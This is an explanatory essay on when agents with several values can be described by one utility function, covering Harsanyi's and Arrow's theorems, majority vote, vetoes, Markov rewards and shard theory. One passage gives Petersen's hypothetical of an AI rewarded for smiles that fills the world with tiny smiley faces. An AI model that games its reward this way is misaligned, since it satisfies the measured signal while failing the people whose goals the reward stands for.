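This tenant still has a utility function. We can give 4 to the beach flat at £400, 3 to the central flat at £400, 2 to the central flat at £500 and 1 to the beach flat at £500. The interaction between price and the other attributes only rules out a function that scores size, location and price separately and adds the results. But a function with interactions may need a number for every combination of attributes, which is 1,024 numbers for ten yes-or-no attributes. An additive function needs only 20, one for the presence of each attribute and one for its absence.

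*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that when preferences aren't separable, the list of attributes is missing something the agent cares about. Suppose someone wants four friends to be equally happy. They prefer happiness levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2), so whether they prefer 8 or 2 for the last friend depends on the levels of the other three. If we add equality as an attribute, a sum may fit these preferences. Adding an attribute is often reasonable, but if we do it whenever a sum fails, no preferences could count as evidence against the claim that values add.

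According to the notes, an agent's cravings and its moral convictions probably add up too, because the agent plausibly prefers the morally better of two worlds that satisfy its cravings equally well. This only supports weak separability, which isn't enough for addition. Each motive plausibly counts in an option's favour, but how much one counts could still depend on the other.

A sum that fits an agent's choices between certain outcomes may not fit its choices between lotteries, as with the commuter's weighted total. An agent that multiplies its scores on two values ranks certain outcomes exactly as if it added their logarithms. But if it can have either scores of (2, 4) for certain or an even gamble between (1, 1) and (4, 4), it gambles, because the expected product is 8.5 for the gamble and 8 for the certain option. An agent that maximises the expected sum of logarithms takes the certain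 option, because it values the gamble only as much as a certain product of 4.

### Harsanyi's theorem within one agent

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 does cover lotteries. It was about how a society should combine the preferences of its members, but Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies it to the competing interests of a single individual too. For an agent with several values, it has three premises:

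1. For each value $i$, the ranking of lotteries by that value alone satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so some utility function $U_i$ represents it.
2. The agent's overall ranking of lotteries also satisfies the axioms, so some utility function $U$ represents it.
3. Whenever two lotteries tie on every value, the agent is indifferent between them. This is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$ such that

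$$U = c + \sum_i w_i U_i.$$

The proof is easiest to see with two values. Suppose that some outcomes score (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and call the agent's utilities for them $c$, $c + w_1$ and $c + w_2$. What is the agent's utility for an outcome that scores (0.3, 0.5)? Compare it with a lottery that gives a 30% chance of (1, 0), a 50% chance of (0, 1) and a 20% chance of (0, 0). The lottery's expected scores are also 0.3 and 0.5, so the two options tie on both values and the agent is indifferent between them. The agent's utility for the lottery is

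$$0.3(c + w_1) + 0.5(c + w_2) + 0.2c = c + 0.3w_1 + 0.5w_2,$$

so that must be its utility for the outcome as well.

For an outcome that scores (1, 1), the probabilities in such a lottery would add up to more than 1. Instead, we can compare an even gamble between (1, 1) and (0, 0) with an even gamble between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gambles have an expected score of 0.5 on each value, so the agent must be indifferent between them, and its utility for (1, 1) is therefore $c + w_1 + w_2$. Similar gambles determine the utilities for all other scores.

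None of the premises involves addition, and each looks harmless, but together they rule out a preference for balance between the utilities of different values. Suppose an agent has two values and, for the sake of balance, prefers utilities of (10, 10) to both (20, 0) and (0, 20). An even gamble between the two unbalanced outcomes gives each value an expected utility of 10, so by the third premise it is as good as (10, 10). The agent would then have to prefer the gamble to both of its possible outcomes, which an expected utility maximiser can't do. The agent could still prefer a balance of goods, such as moderate amounts of pleasure and safety over a lot of one and none of the other, if the utility of each levels off as the amount grows.

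Pitis points out that the weights don't depend on the situation or the agent's plans. The weights can be zero or negative, because Pareto indifference applies only when options tie on every value. To get positive weights, we also need to assume that the agent prefers any option that is better on one value and no worse on the others. The theorem also assumes the same probabilities for every value, so it fails if the values come with different beliefs.

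### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem shows that the weights exist but doesn't give their values. Each $U_i$ has an arbitrary unit and zero. If we multiply every safety utility by ten and divide safety's weight by ten, every choice stays the same. So "safety has a weight of 0.5" means nothing until we say what one unit of safety is and how it compares with one unit of pleasure.

An observer can choose the units and then work out the weights from the agent's choices. This doesn't help an agent that is still making up its mind, or an engineer who is building one. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, tells the story of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had an offer from Harvard. A colleague told him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa is supposed to have replied that this was serious. In fact, he later said, he and his wife scored and weighed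 ten objectives. Petersen makes up scores for three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Either choice of weights gives the Raiffas a valid utility function, but the two functions rank different places to live highest. After doing the calculation, the real Raiffas committed to a choice in every way except formally, then waited a week to see how they slept. They seem to have treated their weights as a guess they could still revise.

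### Caps, thresholds and strict priority

An agent can have a utility function without adding up its scores. It might ignore any safety above 8, subtract 100 points from an outcome whose safety is below 3, or judge each outcome by its lowest score. Each of these rules gives every outcome one number, and an agent that ranks lotteries by the average of that number satisfies all four axioms.

Where a rule like this isn't a weighted sum, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the agent violates Pareto indifference. For example, suppose the agent ignores safety above 8. A certain safety of 8 and an even gamble between 6 and 10 have the same expected safety, but the agent values the gamble at only 7. We can fix this by building the cap into the utility function for safety, since the cap involves only one value. We can't do this for an agent that judges outcomes by their lowest score, because that rule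 depends on how the values compare.

The agent could instead average each value's score over the possible outcomes first, then apply its rule to the averages. This respects Pareto indifference, but now the agent may violate the axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show this for an agent that maximises one expected score while keeping another above a limit. Suppose an agent wants as much expected pleasure as possible, provided that its expected safety is at least 0:

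| Option | Expected pleasure | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The agent prefers A to B because B is below the safety limit. Mixing each option with C at even odds gives two gambles. The gamble on A and C has an expected pleasure of 0.5, while the gamble on B and C has an expected pleasure of 1.5 and an expected safety of exactly 0. Both gambles are allowed, so the agent prefers the one that contains B, which violates independence.

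It also violates continuity. Let D be an option that scores 0 on both values. The agent ranks A above D and D above B, so continuity requires some gamble between A and B to be exactly as good as D. But a gamble with any chance of B, however small, has negative expected safety, so it is worse than D. A gamble with no chance of B is just A, which is better than D.

Under strict priority, as in Take The Best, an agent compares options on its most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. A weighted sum can produce the same ranking when each value is scored yes or no. But if the agent puts safety before pleasure in this way, and each can take any value from 0 to 1, no real-valued function represents its preferences, even when outcomes involve no risk.

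To see why, suppose there were such a function $u$. At any safety level $s$, the agent prefers a pleasure of 1 to a pleasure of 0, so there is a gap from $u(s, 0)$ up to $u(s, 1)$. The gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because the agent prefers every outcome at a higher safety level to every outcome at a lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so we could assign a different fraction to each safety level. But all the fractions can be put in a single endless list, and no such list can contain every safety level between 0 and 1. There are therefore fewer fractions than safety levels, so $u$ can't exist.

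A real agent measures safety with limited precision, so its safety scores take only finitely many values and some utility function will represent its choices among outcomes that are certain. With lotteries, though, expected safety can again take any value in a range. An agent that compares lotteries by expected safety first also violates continuity, because no amount of pleasure can make up for the slightest loss of expected safety. According to Bowling and colleagues, Hausner dropped continuity from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in 1953 and represented preferences with several numbers instead of one. The agent can compare these numbers in order, which suits strict priority.

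### The geometric mean of expected scores

Some people think an agent with several values should sometimes violate independence. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups together techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average rather than an ordinary one. For an agent with two equally important values, we can take the expected score of a lottery $L$ on each value and then the geometric mean of the two:

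$$G(L) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_L[u_1] \cdot \mathbb{E}_L[u_2]}.$$

If one value matters more, its expected score gets a larger exponent.

Let X score 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, and let Y score 0 and 1. Then $G(X) = \sqrt{1 \times 0} = 0$, and $G(Y) = 0$. An even lottery between them has an expected score of 0.5 on each value, so its geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to getting either option for certain.

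This breaks independence. The agent finds Y at least as good as X. If we replace each option with Y half the time, Y stays the same and X becomes the even lottery between X and Y. Independence then requires Y to be at least as good as the lottery, but the agent strictly prefers the lottery. No utility function on outcomes can make a coin toss between X and Y better than both, so none fits this agent.

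The agent still ranks all lotteries completely and transitively, so $G$ is a utility function if we treat whole lotteries as the options. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking, so the agent still prefers the coin toss and violates independence. The result is a sum of logarithms of expected scores, not the expected value of a function on outcomes. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a forum post from 2025, therefore incorrectly suggests that taking logarithms would turn the agent into an expected utility maximiser.

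Garrabrant's case for accepting this is about fairness. The forum post retells his example of a married couple who make decisions as one agent. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, which suits the husband. They may also get the chance to move to San Francisco, which the husband would like even more. With that possibility in view, they plan to move to Atlanta if San Francisco falls through. We can reproduce this pattern by giving the husband and wife scores of 0.6 and 0.2 for Boston, 0.1 and 0.9 for Atlanta, and 1 and 0.2 for San Francisco, with an even chance that San Francisco works out:

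| Plan | Husband's expected score | Wife's expected score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Atlanta | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| San Francisco if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| San Francisco if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The husband already gains a lot from the chance of San Francisco, so the couple let the wife's preference decide the other case. If an agent should be fair to its own values in the same way, it has a reason to violate independence.

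The standard reply is that such agents can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory by describing a series of trades that exploits anyone who violates it. Suppose the couple plans on Atlanta, and San Francisco falls through. If they then compare Atlanta and Boston afresh, they prefer Boston and will pay a small fee to change the plan. They could have avoided the fee by planning on Boston from the start.

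Garrabrant answers that the couple would stick to their fair plan and refuse to switch. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson's book includes a chapter against it. The two sides disagree about whether a possibility that is gone should still affect what the agent does. If it should, the couple lose nothing, but they have to remember how likely San Francisco was, since with these scores they choose Atlanta only if the chance was above about 5%. Treating "Atlanta after missing out on San Francisco" as a separate outcome wouldn't let a utility function describe their choices, because that outcome's utility would have to depend on the probability of San Francisco as well as on what happened, and expected utility theory doesn't allow that.

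With the geometric mean, we don't need a common unit, because multiplying all of one value's scores by ten doesn't affect the ranking. But we do need a meaningful zero for each value. If we add 1 to all the husband's scores, the product for Boston becomes 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 and the product for Atlanta becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the couple now prefer Atlanta. With a weighted sum, adding 1 to all of one value's scores wouldn't change the ranking. In bargaining between people, the natural zero is what each person would get without an agreement. The equivalent is much less clear for safety and pleasure in one agent, because the agent can't split in two and pursue each separately.

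### Replacing several rewards with one

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives at each step. The usual aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. Researchers have asked when one Markov reward can replace several.

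In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a system with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected total on each reward. They prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all the policies the same way, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. A single Markov reward can therefore replace only rules that are equivalent to a linear weighting. Except in trivial cases, such as when one reward always has the lowest total, it cannot replace rules that give one reward strict priority over another, maximise the lowest total, count how many totals reach a threshold, or maximise one total subject to a limit on another.

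Skalse and Abate compare their result with Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's proof can use every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, whereas theirs must handle infinitely many courses of events and can use only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

The result depends on what it means for a reward to capture a task. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward is enough for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, because systems in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must distinguish between imperfect ones. This requirement seems fair for training, but it is stricter than we need to describe the choices of an agent whose policy we already know.

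For some sets of policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal, even if it doesn't have to reproduce a full ranking. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a system moves between two states and should take a different action in each, but either action can go with either state. If a Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so taking the same action everywhere is optimal too.

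However, an agent can have a utility function without having a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, we can always construct a reward by paying the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raises the utility of its history. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. To get a Markov reward, we need a fifth axiom about time. It says that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which depends only on that step. The five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form

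$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front of it, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1.

The paper's example is a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Suppose its designer judges each journey by the lower of its total scores for safety and timeliness. Two journeys that score (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good, since the lower score is 0 in both. If both journeys begin with an extra step that adds 1 to safety, they score (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the first is better. No factor $\gamma(t)$ can turn indifference into a preference, so the fifth axiom fails. The designer still has a utility function over journeys, but no Markov reward on individual steps matches it. One solution is to include the running totals in the state, so that the reward can depend on them.

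Despite these theorems, engineers can build systems that follow the other rules. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priority and for maximising one reward subject to a limit on another. These systems don't reduce to maximising one Markov reward.

### Blending many simple values

Petersen proposes building a single final value, which an agent pursues for its own sake, out of many simpler values. He calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for blended goals. The designer gives the agent a list of simple rewards and constraints on how they relate, and a rule combines these into one number. For example, one reward might always have to outweigh another, or the agent might receive a large penalty if its total for some reward over a period falls too low. Petersen doesn't want the simple values to be freely exchangeable, because then we might as well treat their sum as the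 only value.

Petersen wants to give an artificial agent a goal too complex to write down, such as human happiness. An agent rewarded only for seeing smiles might fill the world with tiny smiley faces. Petersen suggests also rewarding it for laughter, contented sighs, people's reports of their own happiness, certain brain scans and an absence of coercion. The agent would then have to balance signals that sometimes conflict, and it might come to suspect that a single phenomenon underlies most of them and try to find out what it is.

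If the rule gives every complete history one number and the agent maximises its expected value, the agent has a utility function, however complicated the constraints are. The function needn't be a weighted sum, and a penalty that depends on a stretch of time generally won't be a Markov reward. The rule guarantees that the function exists, so we don't need a hidden phenomenon such as happiness to explain it. Petersen argues that there must be some further value because hard choices between our objectives don't feel arbitrary, and some combinations seem better than others. That is some evidence that people have a ranking they haven't yet worked out, but weaker evidence that a machine given the same signals would settle on the same ranking, since many rules could give the same results in familiar cases but different results in new ones.

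Petersen acknowledges a version of this worry, which he calls the recipe problem. He expects it to be hard to find out which simple values to combine, and how, to get a goal that is good for people. Cooks can improve a recipe by trial and error, but he thinks an error with a superintelligent machine would probably leave no chance to try again.

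## Which ways of weighing actions rule out a single utility function?

Even with constraints and penalties, Petersen's blended goals give each outcome one number, and the agent ranks outcomes by that number. Under other choice rules, an option has no number of its own, because the agent compares it with the other options, with the range of scores among the available options, or with what the agent already has. Two agents can therefore give every option the same scores on the same values even though only one of them has a utility function.

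### Majority vote

Suppose two agents both score three options like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Pleasure | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cheapness | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 6 |

One agent adds up the scores and ranks A first, B second and C last. The other compares the options in pairs and prefers the one that scores higher on more values. It prefers A to B, because A is safer and cheaper, and B to C, because B is safer and more pleasant. But it prefers C to A, because C is more pleasant and cheaper. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

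The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785 as a problem for voters. In 1954 Kenneth May used it to explain why one person's preferences might form a cycle. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, describes someone comparing three universities by research, teaching and external impact. Nurmi argues that majority rule is a natural way to combine criteria of roughly equal importance, so a person whose preferences form a cycle needn't be irrational. However, the rule ignores the size of each difference. In the table, A beats C by 9 points on safety and still loses, because C leads by one point on each of the other two values.

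When all three options are available, each loses to another, so the rule doesn't pick one. The agent could compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, but whichever option it leaves until last will win. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

The order of the steps can matter even with two options. Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, imagines someone who has to appoint one of two applicants, X and Y, on the advice of three people. Each adviser says which applicant is better in each of three areas:

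| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Better in most areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | X | Y | X | X |
| Adviser 2 | X | X | Y | X |
| Adviser 3 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Better according to most advisers | X | Y | Y | |

Two of the three advisers favour X overall, but Y wins two of the three areas. Nurmi concludes that the person has no preference between X and Y. That follows only if the person has not settled which majority to take first, because someone who always starts with the advisers prefers X.

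Majority vote doesn't always rule out a utility function. For the commuter, walking beats both cycling and the bus on two values out of three, and cycling beats the bus on two out of three, so a utility function fits. It ranks cycling above the bus, while the weighted total ranks the bus higher. If three values ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be only 1 in 18.

In some cases, a majority vote among values can't produce a cycle. Suppose an agent is choosing how warm to keep its house. Thrift favours cold, then mild, then hot. Comfort favours the reverse. Health favours mild, then hot, then cold. Under each value, one temperature is best and the others get worse the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of rankings all have this shape along the same line, majority vote always gives a transitive ranking, with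 the median of the best points at the top. Here the agent prefers mild to hot and hot to cold.

### Arrow's theorem within one agent

Perhaps a better rule could turn any set of rankings into one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible under conditions that look mild. His theorem was about combining the preferences of a society's members, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, we can put criteria in the place of people. The conditions then are:

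1. The rule works whatever rankings the values give.
2. The agent's overall ranking is always complete and transitive.
3. If every value ranks one option above another, so does the agent.
4. No value is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the agent always follows.
5. The agent's preference between two options depends only on how each value ranks those two.

If there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority vote violates transitivity. Strict priority makes the most important value a dictator.

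Scoring options by rank breaks the last condition. Suppose safety ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D, while pleasure and cheapness both rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. Now suppose safety's order is A, C, D, B instead. A wins by 10 to 9, although each value still ranks A and B in the same order.

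May took the theorem to show that we should expect cycles when a person's criteria conflict. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed, arguing that a moral value ranks given options in only one way, whereas people can change their minds. An agent would then only need a rule that works for the rankings its values actually give, rather than every possible set of rankings. Her argument is a good reason to drop the first condition when the options are fixed, and the commuter's majority vote shows that a rule can work for some rankings and fail for others.

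But in 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single set of rankings. They replace the fifth condition with a requirement to treat similar pairs alike. If every value ranks A against B the same way it ranks C against D, the agent must also rank the two pairs the same way. An agent has to meet this requirement if it looks only at which values favour which option, but not if it also considers what the options are like or how strongly each value favours them.

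Adding scores avoids Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that use only rankings. In the cycle example, the rankings show that A is safer than B but less pleasant, and the scores show that A is ahead by 7 on safety and behind by 2 on pleasure. Their sums give a complete and transitive ranking in which no single value is a dictator and the comparison of A with B doesn't depend on C.

This only works if the scores are comparable across values. Multiplying every pleasure score by ten doesn't change how pleasant the options are relative to one another, but it changes the totals for A, B and C to 22, 34 and 24, so B now has the highest total. If nothing determines how a unit of pleasure compares with a unit of safety, we have no reason to prefer one set of totals to the other. Amartya Sen proved that knowing how strong people's preferences are doesn't avoid the impossibility unless we can compare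 those strengths between people, and the same applies to values.

An agent may not need units, though, if it grades each option on each value as excellent, good, acceptable or poor and ranks the options by their middle grade. If we treat the original scores as grades, the middle ones are 2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so B wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of graders (here, values) is odd. But "good" has to mean the same for safety as for pleasure. If the standards can differ widely, grades give no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies.

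### Scores that depend on the menu

An agent can put its values on a common scale by comparing the options available to it. For each value, it scores the best available option 1 and the worst 0, with the others in between. It then adds up each option's scores using fixed weights.

Suppose the weights are 0.55 for safety and 0.45 for pleasure. Option A scores 10 for safety and 0 for pleasure, and option B scores 6 for safety and 5 for pleasure. When these are the only two options, A is best on safety and worst on pleasure, so A gets 0.55, B gets 0.45, and the agent chooses A.

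Now add option C, which scores 0 for safety and 4 for pleasure:

| | Safety, rescaled | Pleasure, rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 + 0.45 = 0.78 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

C comes last, but adding it makes the agent switch from A to B. As with the cake eater, the two choices require opposite rankings of A and B, so no utility function defined on the options alone can fit both.

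The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 never change, but the rate at which the agent trades safety for pleasure does. With two options, safety ranges over 4 points and pleasure over 5. One point of safety adds 0.55/4 to the total and one point of pleasure adds 0.45/5, so a point of safety is worth about 1.5 points of pleasure. Adding C widens the range of safety to 10 points, which reduces the worth of a point of safety to about 0.6 points of pleasure. Choosing B over A means giving up 4 points of safety for 5 of pleasure, so the agent prefers B only if a point of safety is worth less than 1.25 points of pleasure.

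Any other losing option that scores below about 5.1 for safety and between 0 and 5 for pleasure would have the same effect as C. Someone who controls which options are available can therefore change what this agent chooses by adding an option it won't choose.

Counting points by rank has the same problem if the agent recounts for each menu. In the four-option example, A won by 10 to 9 after B became the least safe option. If C and D are then removed and the agent recounts, giving two points for first place and one for second, B wins by 5 to 4.

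A fixed scale removes the problem. If the agent always divides both scores by 10, B beats A by 0.555 to 0.55 with or without C. We could also keep the agent as it is and let utility depend on the menu as well as the option, as we did for the cake eater. If we included the rescaling rule, the function would still predict choices from new menus, but it would describe how the agent weighs options in each situation instead of giving a fixed measure of how good each option is.

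### Vetoes

Arrow's second condition requires both strict preference and indifference to be transitive. If we drop the requirement for indifference and keep everything else, some rules satisfy all the conditions. But Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule gives a veto to each value in some group. The agent prefers one option to another whenever every value in the group ranks it higher, and never when any of them ranks it lower.

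The forum post *Why Not Subagents?* has an example of this kind, in which David and John share a pizza. They exchange it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. We can treat the pair as a single agent with two values:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility for John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The pair will trade mushroom for pepperoni. They won't trade mushroom for anchovy, because John would be worse off, or anchovy for mushroom, because David would be. For the same reasons, they won't trade pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. So the pizza they end up with depends on the one they start with. If someone offers them pepperoni, they accept when they have mushroom and refuse when they have anchovy.

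According to the post, no utility function can represent an agent's preferences if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but it won't trade anchovy for either of them, or either of them for anchovy. If refusing to trade meant indifference, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same utility, which contradicts the pair's preference for pepperoni.

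The pair makes an exchange exactly when it raises both David's utility and John's. David's utilities alone would predict that the pair gives up pepperoni for anchovy, which it refuses to do, so we need both sets of utilities to predict the exchanges correctly.

In this example, one set of utilities is enough if we add a bonus for keeping the current pizza. Cheese gets a utility of −2, mushroom 0, anchovy 1, pepperoni 2 and sausage 4, and whichever pizza the pair already has gets a bonus of 1.5. Pepperoni is worth 2 more than mushroom, which exceeds the bonus, so the pair trades mushroom for pepperoni. Anchovy is within 1 of both, so the pair doesn't trade it for either of them, or either of them for it. Every other exchange also comes out right.

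The repair fails if we add olives, which both David and John rank between mushroom and pepperoni. The gap between mushroom and olives and the gap between olives and pepperoni must each exceed the bonus, so mushroom and pepperoni must be more than two bonuses apart. Anchovy then can't be within one bonus of both, as the repair requires. A function with a different bonus for each pair of toppings could still fit, but it would need to record each refusal separately.

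The veto rule also doesn't determine what the pair should choose when they have no pizza yet and can have either mushroom or anchovy, so they need a further rule for that case. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that David and John would do better by trading away some of their vetoes, which would make their joint preferences complete.

### Values without a common scale

Vetoes leave preferences incomplete even when every value has precise scores. Some writers think preferences can also be incomplete because the values themselves have no common scale. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, gives the example of someone who wants both income and love. There may be no meaningful way to convert one into the other, or even to rank combinations of the two.

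One objection is that people do choose between income and love, and by choosing they reveal how much of one is worth how much of the other. If someone turns down a raise of £5,000 a year because the job would take up one evening a week with their partner, those evenings seem to be worth at least £5,000 a year to them.

Edmonds replies that this is circular. A utility function is supposed to explain and predict choices, so it explains nothing if we infer it from the choice we want to explain. It is useful only if it also predicts what the person does in another context. If the same person later gives up the same evening for a raise of £3,000, and nothing else relevant has changed, the £5,000 was never a stable exchange rate. On this view, whether values share a scale is partly an empirical question, and Edmonds offers no experiments to settle it.

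Edmonds gives an example from chess. Early in a game, players can't work out which moves will win, so they go by indicators such as how many pieces they have, how far their pawns have advanced and how much time is left. The trade-offs between these indicators vary with the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that the trade-offs result from the decision rather than motivate it.

This shows that a fixed weighting of the indicators won't predict a player's moves. But the indicators are means to winning, and even a perfect player who cared only about winning would weigh them differently in different positions. Such a player would have a simple utility function over the results of games. The example would be stronger evidence if the trade-offs also varied when the position and opponent were the same, which Edmonds says might happen.

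In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable values, which no common unit measures, from incomparable values, which we can't rank at all. There may be no unit that measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to someone's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more. An agent can therefore have a utility function that ranks its options even if its values have no common unit.

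Chang thinks that widespread incommensurability would make models such as expected utility theory inaccurate at best. This is a serious problem if their utilities are meant to measure how valuable things are, but less of one if they only represent choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gets its unit of utility from the gambles an agent accepts, not from anything the agent's values have in common.

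Chang's small-improvement argument challenges the idea of a single ranking more directly. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, then adding whipped cream to make the pie tastier would also make it better than the sorbet. But you may still find that neither the sorbet nor the pie with cream tastes better. In that case, the plain pie was neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. No assignment of numbers can reproduce these judgements, for the same reason that none worked for the pizzas.

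Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some say one dessert must be better, or the two exactly equal, and you just can't tell which. Chang (2002) replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you now. Others say the desserts are incomparable, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang argues that the desserts may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation in which they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

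All of this concerns judgements, but if someone asks you to pick a dessert, you will pick one, and your choices may or may not fit a utility function. Suppose you always choose pie with cream over plain pie, and toss a coin to decide between sorbet and either pie. The two coin tosses have four equally likely outcomes, and three of them produce choices that fit a utility function. In the fourth, you choose plain pie over sorbet and sorbet over pie with cream, which forms a cycle because you also choose pie with cream over plain pie. An observer who saw only one choice from each pair of desserts would therefore usually conclude that your preferences were complete and transitive.

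### Letting chance pick the value

An agent can also use chance to decide which of its values to follow. Suppose the commuter draws one value at random each evening, with a probability equal to that value's weight, and takes the action that scores highest on it. It draws safety half the time and takes the bus, pleasure 30% of the time and cycles, and cheapness 20% of the time and walks. Walking is therefore its least frequent choice, even though walking has the highest weighted total and the commuter would always walk if it added up its scores.

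No single utility function explains these frequencies, although one that ranks all three actions equally would allow them. A fixed probability distribution over three utility functions, one for each value, describes this agent. The function that determines its choice varies from evening to evening. If the agent instead drew a value once and kept to it, one function would fit all its choices, and only the observer would be unsure which.

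The distribution also predicts how choices change when the available options change. Without the bus, safety and cheapness both lead to walking and pleasure still leads to cycling, so the commuter should walk 70% of the time and cycle 30%.

Such predictions can be false. Suppose an agent draws its utility function from the same distribution every time, and each function has a single best option on every menu. Adding an option to the menu then can't make any existing option more likely to be chosen, because under each function the best option either stays the same or becomes the new one. The agent that rescales its scores to fit the menu violates this. It never chooses B from a menu of A and B, but always chooses B once C is added, so even a distribution over utility functions on the options can't describe it.

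An agent's most frequent choices may not give a single ranking either. Under a definition that May proposed and Nurmi restates, an agent prefers A to B in a given setting if it is more likely to choose A than B when those are the two options. Take the scores from the start, where majority vote led to a cycle, and suppose the agent draws one of the three values with equal probability each time it chooses. It chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Its preferences are therefore cyclic by May's definition, even though each choice maximises one of three transitive functions.

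### How the rules compare

The table lists the conditions each rule can violate when options are certain. Some agents that follow these rules still have a utility function, as the commuter does under majority vote.

| Choice rule | Property it can break | What describes the choices instead |
|---|---|---|
| Add scores on fixed scales | None | One utility function |
| Majority vote between pairs | Transitivity | The values' rankings, plus an order of comparison for larger menus |
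| Add scores rescaled to the menu | An option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from a smaller one | A function of the option and the menu |
| Give every value a veto | Completeness | Several utility functions and a starting point |
| Judge options whose values share no scale | Completeness of judgements | The judgements, plus a way of picking when they give no answer |
| Draw one value at random each time | The same menu always leads to the same choice | A probability distribution over utility functions |

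## What happens when a value's weight depends on the situation?

The commuter's weights stayed the same until news of a robbery changed them. Many people's priorities seem to shift more often, depending on where they are and what is in front of them. According to shard theory, a hypothesis from AI safety research about how people and trained AI systems develop values, such shifts are normal.

### Shard theory

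In shard theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. These influences, or shards, form through reinforcement. Suppose a baby grabs a cup of juice and tastes something sweet. The reward strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing just before, so the baby is more likely to do the same when it next sees juice. After many such events, the baby reliably tries to get juice whenever it sees some. Once the child can plan, the same shard also makes it favour plans that lead to juice.

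An adult who values candy might have thousands of small rules that each apply in particular situations. One makes the person reach for candy when they see it. Another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry and candy is easy to obtain. The person would still value candy if a few of these rules disappeared or applied in slightly different situations. Similarly, someone who values doing well at school has rules that, in many situations, favour plans that lead to learning, good grades or the respect of classmates.

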